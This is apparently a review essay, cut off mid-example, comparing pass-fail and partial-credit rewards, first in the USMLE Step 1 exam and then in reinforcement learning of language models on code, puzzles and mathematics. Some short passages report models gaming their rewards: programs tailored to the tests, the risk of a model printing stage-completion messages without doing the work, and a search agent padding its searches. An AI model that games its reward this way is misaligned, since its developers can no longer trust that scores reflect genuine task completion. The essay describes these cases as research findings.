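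The largest change from graded to pass-fail rewards in education was probably in Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a test of basic science that medical students usually take after two years of study. Until January 26, 2022, students received a three-digit score as well as a pass or fail, and hospitals relied on the score to choose among applicants for specialist training. Since then, students have received only the pass or fail. The reform aimed partly to reduce the burden of preparation, so less studying would not by itself mean that it had failed.

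USMLE's *Performance Data* gives the percentage of people who passed on their first attempt. American medical schools award the MD or, at osteopathic schools, the DO.

| First-time examinees | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US schools, MD | 98 | 96 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| US schools, DO | 96 | 94 | 89 | 87 | 86 | 89 |
| Schools elsewhere | 87 | 82 | 74 | 72 | 73 | 75 |

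(Canadian schools count as US schools up to 2024 and as schools elsewhere in 2025.)

Pass rates were clearly lower after the change, but they had already begun to fall before it. There are several other possible causes, including a rise in the passing score from 194 to 196 on the day numeric scores stopped being reported. USMLE attributes part of the increase in failures to the higher passing score, but that part is probably small. Scores used to have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so if they followed a bell curve, the higher passing score would raise a 4% failure rate to about 5%, not 7%.

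USMLE also notes that many students changed their test dates around the transition, so the 2022 test-takers may not have been typical. That could distort one year's figures, but it does not explain why pass rates stayed low through 2024. The pandemic is harder to rule out, because it moved much of the teaching online for students who took Step 1 over the next few years, and pass rates partly recovered in 2025, as one would expect if its effects were fading.

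Changes in study habits are more direct evidence of effort. Murphy's *How the switch to pass-fail scoring for USMLE Step 1 is going* quotes Daniel Jurich, of the organization that runs the exam, as saying that students surveyed after the test reported studying fewer hours per day and preparing for fewer weeks in 2022 than in some earlier years. He did not want to imply that they had prepared inadequately.

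Prasad, Perez and Carnevale (2025), in *Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, compared four year groups of about 50 students each at a medical school in Florida. The first two prepared for a scored exam and the later two for a pass-fail one. More students in the scored groups reported studying for over ten hours a day and for over seven or eight weeks. Most students in the pass-fail groups reported six to ten hours a day. Average scores on practice tests did not differ significantly, but the lowest scores in the pass-fail groups were generally 5 to 10 percentage points lower. The school's first-time pass rates were 100% and 98% before the change to pass-fail and 98% and 96% after it. In groups of this size, a difference of two percentage points is one student. If the self-reports are accurate, most of the pass-fail students studied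 considerably less with little effect on their results.

Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, used a better measure than self-reports, the number of practice questions students completed each month. Their medical school, run jointly by an Australian university and a hospital group in New Orleans, can track this number because it pays for its students' access to a large online question bank. Students must pass a readiness exam in early November before they take Step 1 in December or January. The monthly averages for students who passed the readiness exam were as follows.

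| Practice questions per student | 2019–2021, scored | 2022–2024, pass-fail |
|---|---|---|
| July to October | 2,031 | 2,553 |
| November | 737 | 630 |
| December | 965 | 458 |
| Total | 3,733 | 3,641 |

Total practice hardly changed, but its timing did. When Step 1 had a score, students did more questions after passing the readiness exam, because a higher score was still worth having. Under pass-fail reporting, they did fewer than half as many questions in December. This fits the prediction that news about progress changes effort when the reward depends on passing a threshold, since students who learn that they will probably pass gain little from more practice.

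The school's first-time failures rose from 8 of 256 students to 14 of 193. Denton and Gray suspect that easing off after the readiness exam contributed, perhaps because students mistook passing it for a guarantee. The study can't establish this because it doesn't report whether the students who eased off most were the ones who failed, and the higher passing score and the pandemic also affected the school. A weaker incentive also doesn't explain why the later students practised 26% more before November. They may have been aiming to pass the readiness exam, which was pass-fail in both periods, or they may have tired themselves out early.

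No comparable group of American medical students kept the scored version of Step 1, so the study-habit data cannot show how much of the change is due to pass-fail reporting. The next exam in the series, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, offers a partial comparison because it still has a numerical score. Its first-time pass rate for students at MD schools stayed at 98 or 99%, including among those who had taken Step 1 as a pass-fail exam. Any loss of knowledge was therefore too small or too temporary to make many more of them fail. Stronger students could still have done worse without failing. Students also had a new reason to study hard for Step 2, since hospitals could compare them by their Step 2 scores but no longer by their Step 1 scores.

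## Code training: paying for all tests or for a share of them

The fairest comparisons of the two rewards come from programming, where researchers can train the same model twice on the same problems and change only how they convert test results into a reward. When Li and colleagues did this, rewarding the share of tests passed worked no better than rewarding only programs that passed every test, and by one measure it worked worse. Two other teams got large gains from partial credit, but neither simply used the share of tests passed as the reward.

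### The same training under two rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, reason at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The 3,521 training problems came from two public collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the 403 test problems were newer ones from the same collections. Each run lasted 768 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. Over a run, it went through the training problems about 14 times and wrote nearly 800,000 programs.

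The table gives the results in percent, for a single attempt (pass@1) and for at least one success in 16 (pass@16).

| Starting model and update rule | Pass@1, pass-fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass-fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
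| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the run with the pass-fail reward caught up. By the end, pass@1 was about the same under both rewards in three of the four settings and 2.2 points lower under the pass-rate reward in the fourth. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower under the pass-rate reward in all four.

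These differences are small. In the first setting, both models solved 216 of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, and neither solved 164. The pass-fail model alone solved 15 others, and the pass-rate model alone solved 8. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The paper gives no error bars, so the only evidence that the loss in pass@16 is real is that it appears in every setting, but all four use the same test problems.

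The evidence against a large gain from rewarding the pass rate is stronger. If partial credit helps a model learn problems that are too hard to solve outright, the pass-rate run should have solved training problems that the pass-fail run did not. It solved 45 such problems, but the pass-fail run solved 52 that the pass-rate run did not.

Li and colleagues also tried two variants with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight and reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. The other used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the pass-fail reward for the remaining 512. It finished at 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as pass-fail training alone. Starting with partial credit therefore brought no lasting benefit and did no lasting harm to pass@16.

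### Why the extra feedback taught so little

Programs often passed some of a problem's tests but not all, so a lack of intermediate scores does not explain why partial credit didn't help. Among groups whose attempts did not all earn the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of attempts scored between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues then checked whether learning from failed programs moves the model towards a correct one. They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and found 392 problems on which all its attempts failed but for which the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct program, y*. For each problem they made one small update from the failed attempts and calculated

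Δ = log π′(y*) − log π(y*),

where π(y*) and π′(y*) are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct program before and after the update. If Δ is positive, the failures taught the model something useful about y*.

Δ is exactly zero under a pass-fail reward because a group of failures produces no update. Under the pass rate, Δ was spread narrowly around zero. As a check, the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct program, with a reward of 1, to each group. Δ then became clearly more positive under both rewards, so the method can detect progress.

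They repeated the measurement for individual attempts in 20 of the groups. Often some attempts raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled out.

One problem in the study shows how this can happen. The program must replace each whole number in a grid with the remainder when the product of all the others is divided by 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into one huge number and then divided it by each entry. This was fast enough on small grids to pass 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time on large ones. Another attempt took a more promising approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Rewarding the pass rate reinforced the slow approach and discouraged the one that needed only a repair.

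To see how common this is, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one and classify the mistake. They counted a program as helpful if a small fix would probably make it correct, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or seemed tailored to the tests. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the pass rate encouraged at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one.

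That figure depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 classified the programs under the same instructions, the figure fell to 23%, and with stricter instructions it was as low as 21.5%. A problem also counts toward it if just one pair among 16 attempts is badly ranked. Another of their measures varied less across judges and instructions. Among problems with both kinds of program, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one in 29 to 37% of cases. So the pass rate is misleading fairly often, but in most of these problems the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one.

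The measurement of Δ is also hard to reconcile with the training curves. It showed almost no progress at an early stage of training, when the pass-rate reward was speeding up learning. One possible reason is that Δ follows a single correct program, while the update may have made other correct programs more likely. Another is that the measurement excluded groups that already contained a correct program, and the faster learning may have come from those groups.

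### Giving less weight to numerous easy tests

Wang and colleagues put their remedy for numerous easy tests into a training method called VeRPO. It gives test j the weight

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / N_j,

where ρ_j is the share of the model's current programs that pass the test, and N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. Dividing by N_j is the correction for numbers.

Suppose a problem has 40 easy tests that 90% of programs pass and 2 hard tests that 10% pass. Program A passes all the easy tests but neither hard one, while Program B passes 34 easy tests and one hard one.

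| Reward | Program A | Program B | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Hard tests weighted more, no correction for numbers | 6.61 | 6.44 | 6.11 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The pass rate puts program A above the average and program B below it. In the second row, each hard test counts about five times as much as an easy one, but the easy tests outnumber the hard ones twenty to one, so A still scores higher. Training encourages B and discourages A only with the correction for the number of easy and hard tests.

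B may not be the better program to learn from, because it fails six tests that most programs pass. VeRPO treats passing a test that most programs fail as a sign of progress, but this assumption has to be checked by experiment.

VeRPO also keeps a reward for passing every test. The model may write up to four programs for each problem and sees the test results after each one. If the last program passes every test, the whole attempt earns this reward, which shrinks by 5% for each program the model used. Training adds the advantage from this reward to the advantage each program gets from the weighted tests, without dividing by the standard deviation.

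In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B trained on about 7,400 problems, making ten attempts at each. The table shows how often the trained models solved problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, when they could write up to four programs.

| Reward in training | Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail with ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
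| Full-pass reward alone, with the 5% reduction | 34.7% |
| Full-pass reward plus pass rate | 35.8% |
| Full-pass reward plus difficulty weights, no correction for numbers | 35.1% |
| Full-pass reward plus VeRPO's weighted tests | 40.4% |

Training on the pass rate alone scored 2.2 points lower than training on pass-fail, much as it did for Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' experiment. It also scored lower on two of the four other benchmarks, and higher by less than half a point on the other two.

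The full VeRPO method beat ordinary pass-fail training by 8.8 points, but partial credit accounts for only part of that gain. Without partial credit, the model trained with the rest of VeRPO still solved 34.7%, 3.1 points more than with ordinary GRPO. Adding the plain pass rate to the full-pass reward raised that result by only 1.1 points, while adding the weighted tests raised it by 5.8. Giving hard tests extra weight helped here only when combined with the correction for numbers.

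Under pass-fail training, 60 to 70% of the groups gave the model no learning signal. With VeRPO, that share stayed below 25% for most of training. The drop may explain part of the gain, but it cannot be the main reason, because using the plain pass rate as the reward also substantially reduced the number of such groups and still produced a worse model.

In all of these comparisons, the model could revise its program during training. When it had only one try, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, VeRPO's average lead over pass-fail across six benchmarks was 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 when it had up to four tries. A pass-fail reward for the whole attempt gives every program in it the same credit, while VeRPO scores each program separately and can give more credit to a revision that made progress. Some of VeRPO's advantage may therefore come from scoring every revision rather than from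 grading the final result.

### Counting tests up to the first failure

*RefineRL* bases its reward on the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, and squares that share. Two programs that each pass six of ten tests can receive very different rewards, because passes after the first failure don't count. The paper compares this reward with a pass-fail one and with a linear one, which leaves the share unsquared.

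| Program that passes 6 of 10 tests | Pass-fail | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes tests 1 to 6, then fails | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Passes test 1, fails test 2, passes five later ones | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

An ordinary pass rate would give both programs 0.6.

Squaring the reward also changes which programs training encourages. Suppose three programs pass two, six and nine tests out of ten before their first failure. Under the linear reward they earn 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the middle program is slightly above the average of 0.57. Under the squared reward they earn 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81, and the middle program falls below the average of 0.40. A program then has to get closer to a full solution before training reinforces it.

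The researchers tested the three rewards on Qwen3-4B-2507, a later version of one of the models that Li and colleagues used, and kept the training data the same. The percentages are for single attempts at two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Pass-fail | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

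Partial credit clearly worked better than the pass-fail reward, and the squared version worked best. The model learned notably little from the pass-fail reward. In a separate test, where the model could revise its program up to 15 times, it scored slightly lower after pass-fail training than before (70.6% against 71.3% on the older problems).

The training data may be the reason. Nearly half of the 8,700 training prompts asked the model to improve a program it had written earlier, and about nine in ten of those programs were wrong. According to the paper, the model rarely managed to correct a failed program without an error message. With only eight attempts per group, a pass-fail reward would often have given every attempt 0. The paper does not report how often this happened.

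The squared reward does not prevent the misranking that Li and colleagues describe. If the largest tests come last, a brute-force program that passes 84% of all the tests before running out of time earns 0.84², or 0.71. A nearly correct program that mishandles one special case in the second of ten tests earns 0.1², or 0.01. Since the squared reward still worked well, some misranking must be tolerable, at least when the alternative is a reward from which the model learns very little.

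### What developers chose

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly kept the pass-fail reward for contest problems and focused on choosing problems and tests. DeepCoder's developers used only the 15 most challenging tests when a problem had many, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. This saves time and limits the influence of easy tests. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model's official description, adds that the team filtered the problems by difficulty before training.

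Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model trained on the same 24,000 problems. The reward was 1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under GRPO. The starting model already solved about 10,000 of the problems on every attempt, and training discarded any group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues were still using a pass-fail reward when they described training NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026). Their smaller model first learned from solutions written by a stronger one, which raised its score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning with a pass-fail reward then added only 1.8 points. To explain the small gain, they suggest that the model was already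 strong and that the reward was too sparse, partly because a single result had to cover as many as 255,000 tokens.

The IOI gives partial credit by dividing each problem into subtasks, such as solving it for small inputs only, and awarding points for each subtask whose tests a program passes. *MiMo* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, applies this idea to training. Its developers worried that a model might never earn a pass-fail reward on difficult problems. They also discarded groups of attempts that gave no training signal, so such problems wasted many attempts.

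They therefore used the pass rates of several models to sort each problem's tests into difficulty levels, and tried two ways of rewarding programs for passing them. The strict version gives credit for a level only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels. The soft version divides each level's credit equally among its tests. With three levels each worth a third of the reward, a program that passes all the easy tests and half the tests in each other level gets 0.33 under the strict version and 0.67 under the soft one. In both versions, adding more easy tests doesn't make the easy level worth more. VeRPO's correction for the number of tests has the same purpose.

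PRIME, another training method from 2025, uses the plain pass rate for code. Li and colleagues note that PRIME's developers did not study the effect of that choice separately, and that *MiMo* evaluates its reward only briefly. The recipes are therefore better evidence of what developers expected to work than of what works.

### Which differences in design explain the results

Partial credit meant something different in each experiment, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to. Rewarding only the share of tests passed never clearly beat pass-fail rewards in the final results. The large gains came from schemes that withhold most of the reward until a program passes tests that most programs fail, or comes close to passing all of them.

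Li and colleagues' reweighted reward is only weak evidence about VeRPO, although it seems to be an exception because it favoured hard tests and still did not help. For most problems, it labelled the hardest third of the tests as hard, whatever their actual pass rates. If 90% of a problem's tests are easy, about 70% of the tests labelled hard are easy too. The labels also stayed fixed throughout training, while VeRPO recalculates its weights from the model's latest attempts. Li and colleagues describe their version as an approximation of the reward in *MiMo*, some details of which are not public.

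The experiments also differ in how well pass-fail training worked by itself. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the pass-fail model could eventually solve 77% of its training problems in at least one of 16 attempts, which left less for partial credit to add. Partial credit can also help more in smaller groups, where it is more likely that every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 44% of groups of 16 and in 66% of groups of eight, the size used in *RefineRL*. Developers could also reduce these failures by sampling more attempts or choosing easier problems.

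In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the most consistent disadvantage of the pass rate was a lower pass@16, which neither of the other teams reports for its comparison of rewards. VeRPO and the squared reward might share this disadvantage without anyone having noticed. The squared reward did keep its lead when the model could revise its answer repeatedly, but revising one answer differs from making 16 independent attempts.

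The most likely explanation is that partial credit helps when pass-fail training has too few successes to learn from and when the credit mainly rewards progress on hard tests. No experiment has varied these two conditions separately. The most informative next experiment would use VeRPO's weights or the squared reward in the setup Li and colleagues used, with one try per problem and 16 attempts per group, and measure pass@16 as well as pass@1.

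## When no attempt succeeds: partial credit, easier problems and hints

If a language model fails every attempt at a problem, a pass-fail reward gives each attempt 0, so training has nothing to reinforce. More attempts help only if the model occasionally succeeds. Otherwise, the developer has to change the reward, add easier problems, or give the model help with the hard ones.

### From partial credit to full solutions

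Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got a model past this point by changing the reward partway through training. Their puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small new programming language, so no model could have learned it beforehand. Their benchmark, DELTA, contains several families of puzzles in this language. In the HAS family, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain pattern of colours and reject it otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

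Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles.

| Reward | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail throughout | No progress from zero |
| Pass rate throughout | Below 0.01%; the pass rate itself stopped improving after about 100 steps |
| Pass rate as a warm-up, then pass-fail | Below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

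Neither reward was enough alone, probably because each fails at a different stage. At the start there are no full solutions, so only the pass rate can separate better programs from worse ones. Once a few full solutions appear, the pass rate rewards them little more than near misses. Suppose a group of 16 contains one program that passes every test, five near misses that pass 90% of the tests and ten programs that pass half. With the pass rate as the reward, the full solution gets an advantage of 1.69 and each near miss gets 1.20. The near misses' combined advantage is more than three times that of the full solution. Under a pass-fail reward, the full solution gets 3.87 and every other program gets −0.26.

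Full solutions can be very rare when the reward changes. Each step includes 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% produces a full solution about every 13 steps. Reinforcing a success makes further successes more likely, which gives later steps more to reinforce. This process should produce a long plateau followed by a jump, which Sun and colleagues call grokking.

A similar jump occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles, and with Qwen3-4B when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Qwen3-4B could already solve some of the ball problems, so a pass-fail reward was enough without a warm-up, and success in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. On another family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model occasionally succeeded, a 100-step warm-up made training faster and steadier. However, all the runs used the same random seed, so the 450-step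 wait may not be typical.

The warm-up did not always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the pass rate rose a little and then leveled off. The model never wrote a full solution, so a switch to the pass-fail reward would have given it no successes to learn from.

### Mazes, coloured paths and engineering tasks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, show how much the starting success rate matters. They trained a model that answers puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The puzzles include an ordinary maze and FlowFree, in which the model must join pairs of coloured dots on a grid with paths that do not cross. The model first learned from videos of correct solutions and then trained with a version of GRPO, using groups of 16.

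The graded maze reward multiplies a score for connecting start and goal by a score for staying out of the walls. The FlowFree reward is a weighted sum: 35% for leaving the given dots in place, 30% for connected regions of colour, 20% for filling the grid and 15% for valid paths between the dots. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the model solved completely.

| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | After pass-fail reward | After graded reward |
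|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

With 1,000 test puzzles of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference between the two rewards' results on mazes, but not on FlowFree. The graded results come from the paper's main run, which trained on several kinds of puzzle together, so the reward may not be the only difference between the runs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the stall on FlowFree to how rarely the model succeeded, but the average success rate alone doesn't quite explain it. If the model had a 2.4% chance on every grid, about a third of its groups would contain a success, and it should have learned something in 1,000 steps. More likely, it solved a few easy grids often and the rest almost never, in which case all the attempts in nearly every group would have had the same result.

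Partial credit can also reward the stages of a longer job. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for data-science competitions. Such a program has to load the data, train a predictor and save its predictions, and an error anywhere leaves it without a competition score. A program that doesn't produce valid predictions gets −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or building the predictor. A program that does produce them gets its competition score instead, generally between −1 and 1. A program that fails after completing five stages therefore gets −9.5, which is better than failing earlier but still far below the score of a valid entry.

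The program prints a message after each stage to show its progress. An unchanging copy of the model inserts these messages, because the model in training could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

After training, the small model scored on average 22% better across 12 competitions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. That result doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, since Yang and colleagues also changed the training method to give slow-running programs more weight. The model also didn't start from zero, because the team chose competitions for which it had already produced at least one valid entry in 128 attempts.

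### Feedback on every step can be zero too

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about detailed feedback. Their task is to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a particular tip, given a list of which points are connected. In the hard version, the star has ten branches with ten points each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path.

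They tried four training methods, each for up to 1,000 steps or 24 hours, with extra time for the two slowest:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, used only the pass-fail result.
- VinePPO used step rewards like those that Singh and colleagues tested, which credit a step if it raises the share of correct endings.
- Progress Rewards did much the same, but a different policy, called the prover, wrote the endings.
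- Best-of-N-aware training rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, to encourage variety.

All four methods left the success rate at zero. On a much easier star, with three branches of three points, the model started at about 20% and all four methods worked, so faulty software is unlikely to explain the failures.

VinePPO failed because it scores each step by how much it changes the share of correct endings. When every ending is wrong, every step scores 0. Progress Rewards had the same difficulty until Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger provers that already solved 65% or 85% of the hard star-graph problems. About half or more of the steps then received some credit, but the model still learned nothing useful and often repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers solved the task too differently from the model.

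None of these methods gave credit for a partly correct path, for example by counting its correct points. The study is therefore evidence against estimating each step's value from final results when no attempt succeeds. It did not test the kind of partial credit that worked for Sun and colleagues, which a program can receive even if no attempt has ever succeeded.

### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the hard task without changing the reward. They mixed in an equal number of easier stars and trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO.

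| Easier stars in the mix | Result on the hard stars |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | About 85% solved |
| Two branches of five points | No success |
| Five branches of two points | No success |
| All three kinds | The model learned to solve them |

With two branches, the model learned to try both and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten branches. With branches of two points, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to follow a branch to its end and come back. Only the stars with five branches of five points required the full search. A model trained on those alone already solved about 65% of the hard stars.

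Sun and colleagues found the same with their puzzles. They trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on programs that recognise repeating colour patterns, but its success stayed low after training on programs that read the colours as binary numbers and compare them with a threshold. To help, an easier problem therefore has to give practice in the method that the hard one needs.

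Developers can't always tell in advance which easier problems will help with the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every level of difficulty available. This worked in their experiment because one of the three easier kinds was suitable. It may work less well in a large collection where few of the easy problems are closely related to the hard ones.

A more common response is to remove the problems that the model never solves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 mathematics problems, or 15%. Filtering these out saves computation, but eight attempts are too few to show that the model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. A filter can also exclude problems that a better model could solve, so Mistral checked its collection twice.

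The same study trained the model on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, a pass-fail reward based on the known answers worked better than graded scores for each step from a judge model that could not see the answers. The two had worked about equally well on the full set. The judge should have had its greatest advantage on hard problems, but the model had solved 935 of these at least once, so the pass-fail reward still had some successes to reward.

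Sometimes every attempt scores zero because of a fault in the setup, not because the problem is too hard. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a first run on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, in which every attempt hit the length limit before the model had finished its answer. Raising the limit was enough for the model to start learning. Verma advises checking for cut-off answers and for errors in the program that reads them before changing the training method.

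### Hints that disappear during training

A hint makes a hard problem easier without replacing it. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, show the model part of a written solution and adjust the amount to its progress:

1. The model first goes through all the problems without hints.
2. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next round reveals one more piece of the solution. If any attempt succeeds, the next round reveals one piece less.
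3. In each round the model tries the problem with and without the hint. If an attempt with the hint scores higher than all those without it, training makes the model more likely to write that answer when it sees only the original problem.

The last step keeps the model from depending on hints it won't have later. The reward can stay pass-fail, because the hint's job is to produce a success for it to reinforce. If an attempt succeeds with probability p without a hint and s with one, the chance of at least one success in K attempts without a hint and K′ with one is

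1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^K′.

For p = 0.1%, s = 20% and four attempts of each kind, the chance of at least one success is 59%, compared with 0.8% for eight attempts without a hint. Phan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that the time needed to reach a given success rate grows at least in proportion to 1/p without hints, but no faster than log(1/p) with them, where p is the starting rate. If the starting rate is ten times lower, training without hints takes about ten times as long, while training with hints takes only a roughly fixed amount of extra time.

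They tested the idea in a simulation in which hard problems required four difficult decisions. The written solutions were wrong about three of the eight types of difficult decision. Ordinary GRPO solved 99.1% of new easy problems and none of the hard ones. With adjustable hints, the model solved 99.5% of the hard ones after learning from an average of only 7.4 successful attempts with hints per run. These were enough because the same decisions came up again in other problems. When trained to copy the written solutions, the model solved 12.8% of the hard problems because it learned the solutions' mistakes too. Showing the full solution every time let the model copy the final answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the same as guessing, when the solution was removed.

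The gains were smaller for a real language model. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 16.1% on four mathematics tests before training, 19.7% after ordinary GRPO and 26.8% after the new method. The best earlier method in the comparison, which also used hints, reached 21.8%. Some of the gain over GRPO must come from the extra information in the written solutions, since GRPO used only the final answers.

Other methods combine help of this kind with graded rewards. In *H²R* (2026), the model trains with hints of varying detail. A correct answer earns between 0.6 and 1 depending on the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its reasoning. The grading can therefore improve how the model solves a problem, but it can't distinguish between attempts when they all fail, so only the hints can help the model find its first success.

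*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) gives partial credit in mathematics by splitting a hard problem into smaller ones whose answers a program can check. As in *RefineRL*, credit stops at the first failure, so that a model cannot earn credit for later answers without having solved the parts they depend on.

### Why a warm-up did not help with ordinary code

Li and colleagues also started with the pass rate and then switched to a pass-fail reward, but on ordinary programming problems this brought no lasting gain. This may be partly because their model could already solve many of the problems and so needed the pass-rate stage less. That can't be the whole reason, because in their main comparison 22% of the training problems remained unsolved under both rewards.

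The Manufactoria puzzles also had more in common with one another than the ordinary programming problems did. Each ordinary problem came up about 14 times during training, and many of the hard ones probably needed their own technique. The model in the Manufactoria experiment worked on HAS puzzles 21,600 times in the 450 steps before the jump, and what it learned from one puzzle applied to the others, so a single success helped far more. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed collections, where a model seldom returns to any particular hard problem and an average score can hide what happens to the hardest ones.

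In both studies, using the pass rate as the only reward helped early in training but brought no clear advantage by the end. It is still unclear how often a warm-up helps outside specially constructed families of puzzles. Mixing HAS puzzles into an ordinary collection in varying proportions would test this directly.

### Whether rewards should be continuous wherever possible

Verma turns the case for partial credit into a general rule: "Make the reward continuous wherever you can." A continuous reward is a graded one that can take any value in a range. Verma bases this advice on his or her own training runs on one or a few processors. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each competition mathematics problem under a pass-fail reward. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model did not change. Verma almost abandoned the run before noticing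 that the average reward in the other steps was a healthy 0.48.

The book compares a pass-fail reward to a cliff between two plateaus and a continuous one to a ramp. This accurately describes how the reward changes as someone repairs a single program. But training changes the probabilities of different answers, and the average pass-fail reward rises smoothly as a correct answer becomes more likely. When success is very rare, the slope is so small that a few attempts usually won't reveal it. At a success rate of 10% or 50%, there is no plateau. The book's argument is therefore strong for problems that the model almost never solves and weak for the rest.

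Verma accepts pass-fail rewards for tasks that are truly pass or fail, provided the model already succeeds sometimes, but warns against continuous rewards that a model can raise without getting closer to the goal. In one example, a search agent earned a continuous reward for the overlap between its answer and the correct one. This provided a training signal, but the agent ended up making many needless searches.

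The rule is close to what the experiments support, but it is too strong if stated without those exceptions. On the mazes, the graded reward was no better than pass-fail. On the HAS puzzles, a developer who kept a continuous reward to the end would have had a model that solved fewer than one in 10,000.

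## Graded scores from reward models, rubrics and the model itself

Many tasks have no verifier, or have one that rejects correct answers because of how the model wrote them. The score then has to come from a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or the model being trained. All of these graders make mistakes, which affect pass-fail and graded rewards differently.

### Reward-model scores inside a pass-fail check

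On the 250 hard-to-check mathematics problems that Tao and colleagues studied, the checking library Math-Verify recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers. For instance, it can reject a correct list because the items are in a different order from the reference. The reward model recognised more of the correct answers but also accepted more wrong ones. Even with the strictest cut-off they tried, it accepted 18.1% of the wrong answers and recognised 62.4% of the right ones, worse on both counts than the best rule-based checker.

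Their method, HERO, uses both graders. The verifier divides a group of attempts into accepted and rejected, and the reward model ranks the attempts within each set. If x is an attempt's reward-model score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its set, the reward is

rejected: −α + 2α · (x − min)/(max − min)

accepted: 1 − β + 2β · (x − min)/(max − min).

The constants α and β set the width of the two bands. With both at 0.05, a group of five might look like this:

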